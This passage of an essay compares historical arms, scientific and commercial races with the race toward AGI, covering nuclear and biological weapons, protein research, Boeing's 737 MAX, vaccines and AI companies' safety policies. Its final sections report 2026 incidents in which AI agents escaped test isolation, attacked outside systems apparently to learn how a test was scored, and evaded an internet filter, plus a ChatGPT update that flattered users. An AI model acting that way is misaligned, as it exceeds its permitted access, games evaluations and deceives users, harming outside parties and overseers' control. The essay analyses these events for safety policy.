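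The project was more willing to drop precautions that would delay it. The first reactor was supposed to go in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed the building there. Compton instead let Enrico Fermi's team assemble it under the stands of a sports ground in the middle of the city, without asking the university's president. The team did install several ways to shut the reactor down, and the experiment went safely. Doctors working for the project also crossed moral limits. From April 1945 they injected plutonium into hospital patients, without their informed consent, to learn how the body handled it.

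Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought the only defence against a German bomb was the threat of an Allied one. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up, he left. No other scientist is known to have left the project on moral grounds before the bomb was finished. Rotblat later wrote that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, while others hoped the bomb would save lives in the war with Japan or feared for their careers. The project had begun out of fear of a German bomb, but work sped up after Germany's defeat, with Japan now the enemy.

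The United States built the first atomic bomb, but its monopoly lasted only four years. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Anyone who expects the first AGI to give its owner lasting dominance has to explain why rivals would not steal or copy it, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. Automated AI research could be part of the explanation, because an AGI, unlike a bomb, could help design its successor.

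### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit with a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. American politicians and journalists soon warned of a "missile gap". The estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles were too high by a factor of about a hundred.

| Estimate or actual figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
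|---|---|
| American estimate made in 1958, for 1960 | 100 |
| The same estimate, for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| American estimate made in September 1961, for that time | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number in 1961 | about 4 |

The United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had encouraged the mistaken belief that they were ahead by boasting about their production, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates of the Soviet arsenal than the army and navy did. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed missile gap in 1960.

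Photographs from the first successful spy satellites, which began arriving in August 1960, ended the scare but not the build-up. The United States went on to deploy just over 1,000 intercontinental missiles. In October 1961 an American official announced publicly that the United States was far ahead, and Soviet leaders realized that their bluff had failed. In May 1962 they decided to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference, and this brought the world close to nuclear war that October. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up in intercontinental missiles. The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead had helped start a race in which each side's arming drove the other's, much as in Richardson's equations.

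Better information therefore calmed the side that had overestimated its rival, but it also exposed the rival's weakness and gave the rival a reason to take risks. This partly supports Armstrong and colleagues' result that teams take more risk when they learn they are behind.

Both sides in the Cold War arms race cut safety. In October 1960 Soviet engineers were hurrying to test a new missile, reportedly in time for the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. They worked on it while it was fully fuelled on the launch pad, and it exploded, killing dozens of people, perhaps more than a hundred. The United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer who reviewed the accident years later concluded that a single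 switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding.

### Biological weapons after 1969

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. He did this without waiting for a treaty. The weapons were unreliable, nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help poorer states. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It banned developing and stockpiling them but did not provide for inspections.

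The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some former officials later said they had assumed the United States was cheating too. It would have been hard to prove them wrong, because a laboratory that studies a disease to make a vaccine looks much like one that studies it to make a weapon. Jervis's dilemma is worst when defensive and offensive work are this hard to tell apart.

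The Soviet biological weapons programme had no close rival after the United States left the race, but it still had a serious accident. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, apparently because workers had failed to replace an air filter, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from scientists who defected from 1989 onwards, and President Yeltsin ordered its end in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

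The case doesn't fully support either side of the argument about value erosion. The United States kept a moral limit for two decades while its main rival broke it, and suffered no visible disadvantage. But Nixon had given up a weapon that his advisers thought nearly useless. A state that gave up a decisive weapon, relying on a treaty it couldn't verify, might have lost a great deal.

### Bombing civilians, 1939–1945

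The bombing of cities is a harder test, because commanders thought it might decide the war. On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the warring governments to promise not to bomb civilians or undefended cities, as long as their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed, although German aircraft were already bombing Polish towns. In March 1945 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed about 100,000 people. Five months later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

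Part of the change came from retaliation. Britain allowed raids on the industrial Ruhr in May 1940, the day after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. In August German crews bombed London, probably by mistake, and Britain responded by bombing Berlin. Germany then made London its main target. A promise that depends on the other side's behaviour can break down by accident, because the side that is hit can't be sure that a stray bomb was unintended.

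The rest came from the kind of competitive pressure that value erosion describes. British bombers flew at night because enemy fighters shot them down in daylight, but in the dark their crews could rarely find a factory. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. They could hit a city, and in February 1942 the government told Bomber Command to aim at civilian morale. The United States kept to precision attacks on industry for longer. But when these produced poor results in Japan, the US air force replaced the general in charge, Haywood Hansell, with Curtis LeMay, who soon switched to burning cities. LeMay's promotion resembles selection, since the change of method came with a change of commander.

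It's less clear that giving up the limit on bombing cities made anyone stronger. German arms production kept rising until the summer of 1944 despite years of raids, though the bombing did force Germany to move fighters and guns away from the front. Historians still disagree about how much the raids shortened the war. Leaders may have wrongly believed that bombing cities would win the war, or they may have wanted revenge. Either motive would weaken the case as an example of value erosion, which requires that the abandoned value was a real handicap.

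Some limits held during the war. Germany and the Western Allies all had large stocks of poison gas, but none used it on the battlefields of Europe. Each expected retaliation in kind, and gas offered no clear path to victory. The limit on bombing civilians partly returned after the war. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks that treat a whole city as a single target, and guided weapons have made that rule easier to follow. The war shows that competition can destroy a widely accepted restraint within six years, but this competition ended. If it had continued for generations, the restraint might never have recovered.

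### Do arms races lead to war?

After the First World War, many people agreed with Lord Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, that the arms race had made the war inevitable. The 1930s seemed to prove the opposite. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes the argument that the Second World War happened because the democracies failed to outgun Germany and Japan.

Political scientists have used statistics to study whether arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers. For each dispute, he estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing and multiplied the two rates, so the result was high if both sides were arming quickly. Disputes that followed such a race nearly always ended in war, while the others rarely did.

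In 1983, Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's link between arms races and war. Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of countries, so a single outbreak of war could count several times in favour of his theory. His index could also be high when only one side was arming fast. When Diehl changed the coding, the link almost disappeared. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried the rival measures on several sets of disputes and found a positive link with every combination she used, even without the disputed pairs from the world wars. Many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had counted as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war within five years.

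| Study | Disputes | War after an arms race | War without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 (one version) | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, with Diehl's measure | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races and war were unrelated, a difference at least as large as the one Diehl found would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time. For Sample's larger set, the figure is about 0.03 per cent.

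All three studies looked only at disputes that had already begun, so they could have missed any that arming prevented. Suppose that out of 100 pairs of rivals with an arms race, 20 have a dispute and 5 of those go to war, while out of 100 pairs without one, 60 have a dispute and 6 of those go to war. Arms races look dangerous if we compare only the disputes, because 25 per cent end in war with an arms race and 10 per cent without one. But the racing pairs fight slightly fewer wars overall, because arming deterred most of the disputes they would otherwise have had.

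*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) dealt with this problem by identifying arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and it found no sign of deterrence. This is the best evidence against the view that preparing for war keeps the peace, although it doesn't prove that the arms themselves cause disputes or wars. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) had already examined whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Two hostile states will probably both arm and fight, even if the arming doesn't cause the fighting. Gibler and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for this, but it can't remove every doubt about the states' motives.

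Researchers also still disagree about the measurements. Nioutsikos and colleagues report that one group found a mutual build-up between Greece and Turkey in the late 1970s, while another found none in the two countries' whole history, despite four wars and the dreadnought orders of 1912–1914. They note that Sample's later work found a link between arms races and war among major powers only before 1945. Nuclear weapons may have made war too dangerous even for states that were racing. For AGI, then, the period that looks most like the present gives the least support to the claim that arms races end in war. None of these studies measured accidents, the main concern of people who fear a careless race to AGI.

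### What agreement required

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to reactors, and could inspect any country. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the system was working.

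The Soviet Union made the opposite proposal: ban and destroy the bombs first, and discuss controls later. Each side proposed an order of steps that left the other vulnerable. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own research while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. The Soviet proposal required the United States to disarm with no way to detect the Soviet Union's secret programme. Baruch's plan won a majority in the UN's atomic energy commission at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

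The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required much less. A state that could block retaliation by shooting down incoming missiles might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would then build more missiles to get through its defenses. The treaty broke this cycle by limiting each superpower to two defensive sites, and later to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

By then the two sides were roughly equal, so neither had to give up a lead. Missile defences were also expensive and easy to overwhelm, so each side lost little by limiting them. Most important, each side could check the other without sending inspectors. Missile defence needs enormous radars that take years to build, and satellites can photograph them. When the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty prohibited it, American satellites spotted it in 1983, long before it could work, and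 Soviet leaders eventually admitted the violation. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Fearon's model helps explain this stability. In it, two equally matched states build up until a sudden sprint by either would not give it enough of an advantage. A few extra interceptors in 1975 could not have changed the balance before the other side noticed, whereas a few secret bombs in 1946 could have changed it drastically.

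The ABM Treaty did not end the competition, however. Neither the treaty nor the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles limited how many warheads each missile could carry, and both sides added thousands.

### Where the comparison with AGI breaks

Much of what made the ABM Treaty work is missing for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre, but not whether its computers are training a weapon, a medical model or the first AGI. Automated research might also let a developer build in months an advantage that would have taken years in 1975, and Fearon's stable level might not exist.

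AI is also dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a fairly narrow range of uses, but military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors looking for military AI would also have to see a country's economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable, for example with separate hardware. This would ease Jervis's dilemma but do little about a civilian AGI that escaped its owner's control. The closest precedent for dual use is biological weapons, the case in which the treaty failed.

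Private ownership makes an AI race harder to stop in one way and easier in another. Governments owned the weapons in earlier races, so Nixon could end the US biological weapons programme with an announcement. The leading AI developers are companies with investors and customers, and a government that wanted them to stop would need a law or their consent. But two American companies are subject to the same government, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had no common authority above them. A law can bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither has to trust the other to obey it. A national law is less effective once the race includes companies in another country.

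The winner of an AGI race could also be endangered by its own system, whereas an atomic bomb stayed in its bunker until someone used it. Only once in these four cases did a weapon threaten everyone merely by working, when physicists considered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They could answer that question with known laws of nature, but no comparable calculation exists for whether an AGI will follow its owner's intentions. The Manhattan Project is therefore a poor model for safety, even though an American congressional commission has recommended copying it for AGI.

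Four cases are also very few. In each, the feared rival was weaker than believed or not racing at all. Even a random sample of four with that result would be compatible with a true rate of such mistakes as low as 40 per cent. These four are not a random sample, because they are famous partly for their size or for how striking the mistake was. Races that never started are less well known, such as the one Sweden stayed out of when it studied nuclear weapons for years and then signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

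States sometimes underestimate their rivals' progress too. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

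## What commercial and scientific races show

There are few famous military races, but firms and laboratories race each other all the time, so researchers can compare thousands of projects. One of the most detailed measurements comes from structural biology. Scientists in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit.

### Rushed protein structures

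In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 proteins whose shapes scientists solved for the first time between 1993 and 2018. Usually, a team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and fits a model of the protein's atoms to the resulting pattern. Improving the crystal or the model takes time, so a team that fears a rival has to decide when its work is good enough.

The study uses four measures, mostly from a public archive called the Protein Data Bank:

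- A project's potential is how often other scientists could be expected to cite it. Hill and Stein predicted this from facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it.
- A project counts as competitive if a second team had already submitted the same or a nearly identical protein when the first team's version came out.
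- Speed is the time from the X-ray experiment to submission. This leaves out growing the crystal, which can be the slowest step.
- Quality combines three scores: how sharp the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the team set aside for checking, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks the scores itself, so a team can't flatter its own work.

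Among university and company laboratories, a project with high potential (the 90th percentile) had about a 10 per cent chance of being in a race, compared with 6 per cent for a low-potential project (the 10th percentile). The high-potential team finished about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential team, but its quality score was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move a project from the middle of a bell curve into the bottom quarter. The most valuable projects were the worst executed, even when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist.

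Important proteins may be harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size, a good guide to difficulty, shrinks the quality gap by only about a tenth. A better test of whether competition causes the gap comes from publicly funded groups whose task was to map as many protein shapes as possible. They published only 19 per cent of their results in journals and had little reason to fear losing a race. Their work was about as good as other laboratories' on unimportant proteins, but its quality fell much less as importance rose. That difference suggests competition causes about 0.4 of the 0.7 gap. The rest could come from difficulty that size doesn't capture, or from the public groups feeling some competition too.

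The public groups also finished about a year sooner on average, partly because they rarely stopped to write a paper. So fast work was not always careless, but quality suffered when teams hurried to beat a rival.

Hill and Stein then ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project of their own. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned 3.4 per cent fewer checks. Scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks, so the true effect could be larger. A survey of 8,237 researchers found similar responses in most of the ten fields it covered, although fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted answered.

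Later teams eventually recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. It usually required a new crystal and a new experiment, which cost roughly $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The upper figure includes every repeated structure, even those no better than the original, so the true cost is probably well below it.

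### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines are a harder test than protein modelling, because skimping on maintenance or training can kill their customers, while a poor protein model wastes money but rarely hurts anyone. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data from 1957 to 1986 to compare each year's profits at 35 US airlines with their accident rates in the following year. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate was 7.4 per cent lower. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

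This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* is about 0.07). It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself over time, so good management is unlikely to explain both the profits and the safety. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear link. One explanation Rose offers is that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US safety regulator, watches the largest airlines more closely and leaves them less room to economise.

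However, lower profits can reduce safety even when competition isn't the cause. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) finds that safety across the US airline industry worsens when fuel prices or interest rates rise, probably because managers try to save money. Expensive fuel hurts every airline at once, and it would hurt a monopoly too.

A more direct test of competition came in 1978, when the US government stopped controlling fares and routes and let new airlines enter the market. The FAA continued to regulate safety. Rose found no sign that accidents became more likely afterwards, and Stamolampros cites a 1997 study that found no significant effect either. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) used more years of data and found that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978. But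 official accident counts include minor damage, such as a baggage cart hitting a parked plane, so a rising count doesn't necessarily mean more deaths. The evidence gives little support to the fear that opening the market would make flying much more dangerous.

Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, later questioned whether safety rises steadily with profit. He studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target. According to the university, the chance of an accident was 7 per cent lower for every 10 per cent that an airline was above or below its target. Madsen thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without noticing. In the formal models of AI races, too, developers are most tempted to take a shortcut when it could change the result.

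All these differences are between very small risks. Madsen cites an estimate that someone who took a US domestic flight every day would fly for an average of 36,000 years before dying in a crash. Fear of losing customers can't fully explain this record. In the research Stamolampros reviews, a crash costs an airline only about 1 per cent of its market value. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, airlines that flew the same model even gained market share. Regulators and accident investigators probably deserve much of the credit.

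### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft maker can also win sales by making a plane cheaper to adopt, which weakened safety in the case of the 737 MAX. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet that burned about 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new plane. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, told Boeing it was about to place a large order with Airbus. In July 2011 American ordered 260 jets from Airbus and 200 from Boeing, and Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a 1960s design.

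The larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS read only one sensor, although the plane had two. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause a problem, but Boeing kept the design. In 2016 Boeing made the software about four times as powerful and extended it to lower speeds.

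A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing's promise about training had shaped many of these decisions. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required it. At Boeing's request, the FAA let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury later acquitted one of them. The House committee also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, although Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four.

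The FAA relies on Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. By late 2016 it had handed them 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of the employees doing this work said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the more powerful software, so some key FAA engineers didn't know about it.

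On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the plane hit the sea near Jakarta, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance and the crew's response. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days, the FAA among the last. When it let the MAX return after twenty months, it required simulator training for pilots and software that compared both sensors.

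Competition with Airbus explains Boeing's hurry and its resistance to pilot training. It explains the reliance on a single sensor less well, since using both would have cost little. Airbus faced the same rivalry and had no comparable pair of crashes with the A320neo in those years, so competition didn't make the disaster inevitable. The MAX also shows that buyers can add to the pressure against safety. Boeing's airline customers wanted less training, and passengers had no means of judging the software.

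### The vaccine race of 2020

The makers of COVID-19 vaccines had at least as much reason to hurry. The first successful company could expect enormous sales, and more people would die the longer a vaccine took. President Trump had also suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. On 8 September 2020 the heads of nine competing companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, publicly pledged not to seek approval for a vaccine until a large trial had shown it was safe and effective.

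The companies saved time elsewhere, by overlapping stages of testing that usually follow one another and by building up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Governments paid for much of this and ordered doses from several makers in advance, so a company that came second could still do well.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already said that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. In October it added that companies should follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. This rule made approval before the election almost impossible, and the White House delayed it, but the FDA published it anyway. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson each paused their trials that autumn when a volunteer fell seriously ill. Pfizer applied for US authorisation on 20 November, after the election and with the required two months of data.

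Haste still caused mistakes. AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers half doses, which made scientists trust its results less. Hill and Stein attribute the error to extreme time pressure.

Russia and China did not wait for large trials.

| Vaccine | First authorised or used outside trials | Evidence at that point | Later estimate of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinopharm | China, July 2020 | Early trials with hundreds of volunteers | About 79% |
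| Sputnik V | Russia, August 2020 | 76 volunteers | About 92%, though outside scientists questioned the data |
| EpiVacCorona | Russia, October 2020 | About 100 volunteers | Little convincing evidence of any |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Britain, December 2020 | About 43,000 volunteers | 95% |

Two of the three early gambles turned out well, and an effective vaccine saves more lives if people get it sooner. But nobody could have told from the early trials which of the three would disappoint. Russia also lost some public trust by taking the shortcut. In a poll in early 2021 by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 62 per cent of respondents said they didn't want Sputnik V.

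The nine companies continued their trials despite the early approvals. The pledge was probably only part of the reason, because it committed them to little more than regulators already required. It was most useful as a safeguard in case the FDA gave in to political pressure. A company that skipped its trial would have gained nothing in the United States or Europe if the regulators there refused its vaccine. For the same reason, Russia's head start took no sales from Pfizer in those markets.

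### When competition and safety coexist

The cases differ in who suffers from a shortcut, how soon the harm appears and whether anyone outside the company can stop a release.

| Race | Who suffers | When the harm appears | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Later researchers | Often years later | No regulator |
| Airline operations | Passengers and crew | At once, but rarely | The FAA, which can ground an airline |
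| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers and crew | 17 months after the first delivery | The FAA, relying heavily on Boeing's staff |
| COVID-19 vaccines | People who take the vaccine | During trials, or in the weeks and months after release | Regulators that examine the trial data |

In every case most of the harm falls on people who didn't take the shortcut, so who gets harmed can't explain why the vaccine makers held back and Boeing didn't. Early warning helps only if somebody acts on it. The protein archive scores each structure, yet teams still rush because the credit goes to whoever is first. The FAA had a clear warning after the Lion Air crash and left the MAX in service. The clearest difference between the vaccine race and the others is that regulators demanded evidence before release and could refuse a product that lacked it. Four cases can't prove that this made the difference, and the pandemic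 also brought unusual public attention and money. But the airline evidence also suggests that oversight helps, since the link between profits and accidents was weakest where the FAA probably watched most closely.

AI development meets some of these conditions for everyday faults, which customers soon notice, but almost none for a catastrophe. Most of the victims would be outsiders, and the danger might not show until a system was too powerful for its developer to withdraw.

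Outside control over releases is also weak. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a company to get approval before it releases a general-purpose model, though the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn if it poses a serious risk. China requires a security assessment before a chatbot opens to the public, but the assessment mostly covers what the chatbot may say. AI companies have made safety promises, but a company that breaks one can usually still release its product without a regulator's approval.

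Copying the vaccine system would be difficult for three reasons. Unlike a vaccine in a laboratory, an AI system might escape or cause damage while its developer is still testing it, so approval at release could come too late. Borders also protected careful vaccine makers from less careful rivals, but anyone can download an openly released model from another country. Finally, the FDA could set a numerical standard for vaccines because researchers can count infections in trials. Nobody yet has a comparable test of whether an AGI would stay under control, and without one a regulator would have to rely on the developers' engineers even more than the FAA relied on Boeing's.

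## What competing AI companies have done under pressure

American AI companies can usually release a model without anyone's approval, so the main limits on their haste are self-imposed. Several have published safety policies that set out which precautions a model needs at a given level of danger. Some of these policies allow weaker precautions if a rival is careless. Those clauses are the best written evidence that race pressure affects what companies will promise.

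### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards for models that could greatly help someone carry out a biological attack, for example. When OpenAI announced a revision of the framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

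This last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it also ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that developer's. If several careful companies had the same clause, they could all end up with standards just above those of the most careless one. The rationale is that safeguards on one model do little good if a criminal can use another company's model instead. This makes sense for misuse but less sense for loss of control, because a second unsafe system adds a second chance of disaster.

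Anthropic had a similar provision before OpenAI did. A footnote in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate.

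In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models whenever its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped that pledge in the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. In the introduction, Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It still promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Its position is now close to that of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who can take as many precautions as its lead allows.

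Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had not followed its policy with regulation. Anthropic clearly regards competition as a good enough reason to drop a promise. But a company can blame its rivals for a change it wants anyway, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the decision competition explains.

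### Shorter tests and late reports

Much of the evidence about rushed testing comes from anonymous sources. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days because of competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangers were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. It did not dispute that the tests took less time, so the disagreement is about whether they became worse.

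That month, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, similarly wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model "in a relatively short time".

AI companies have released models before publishing safety reports on them, or without publishing one at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July and its safety report about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a report because it did not consider the model advanced enough to need one. All three companies had promised in May 2024 to be open about how they assessed the risks of their most advanced models. Without these reports, outsiders couldn't check the companies' safety claims while the public was already using the models. A late report doesn't prove that a company skipped a test, and Google had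 called its first release experimental.

OpenAI has reported that its 25 April 2025 update to ChatGPT made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it. It withdrew the update within days. The pressure came from customers' ratings, and any link to a rival is indirect. The case also weakens the hope that customers will reward visible safety, since in the trial they preferred the faulty model.

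Former employees make broader accusations. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Both had inside knowledge, but neither statement identifies a precaution that a company dropped because of a rival.

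### From conditional offers to actual pauses

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the same month that he would prefer slower progress, and that if he and Hassabis were the only competitors, he was confident they could work it out between them.

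The two men gave up nothing by making these offers, because the conditions were nowhere near being met. But if they meant what they said, they were in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July faced the same problem of trust. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. He meant that developers should see the possible need and know that their rivals see it too. He wanted companies to begin designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, OpenAI had unilaterally stopped some of its training, but only after a serious incident.

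Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what was supposed to be a closed environment. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

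Both companies then held back some of their work.

| Company | What it stopped | When and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks for the training, disclosed 31 August |
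| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Announced by 25 September, with no end date |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January or later |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Disclosed 30 November, with no end date |

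Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

OpenAI used its August pause to repair the test environment and, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, to move resources into safety. Its September pause followed another escape, on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

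The companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it described its summer pauses. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, just after OpenAI's second pause began, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). By mid-November OpenAI had replaced the shelved model with GPT-6.2 Astra.

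The pauses may have been real even though releases continued steadily, because a company can release a model it trained months earlier, and a training pause affects releases only later, if at all. Still, no pause of known length lasted more than a few weeks, and most followed an embarrassing failure. The pauses show that a developer can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals, which a strict prisoner's dilemma would rule out, but they leave open whether one could stop for a year.

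### Amodei's plan and the replies

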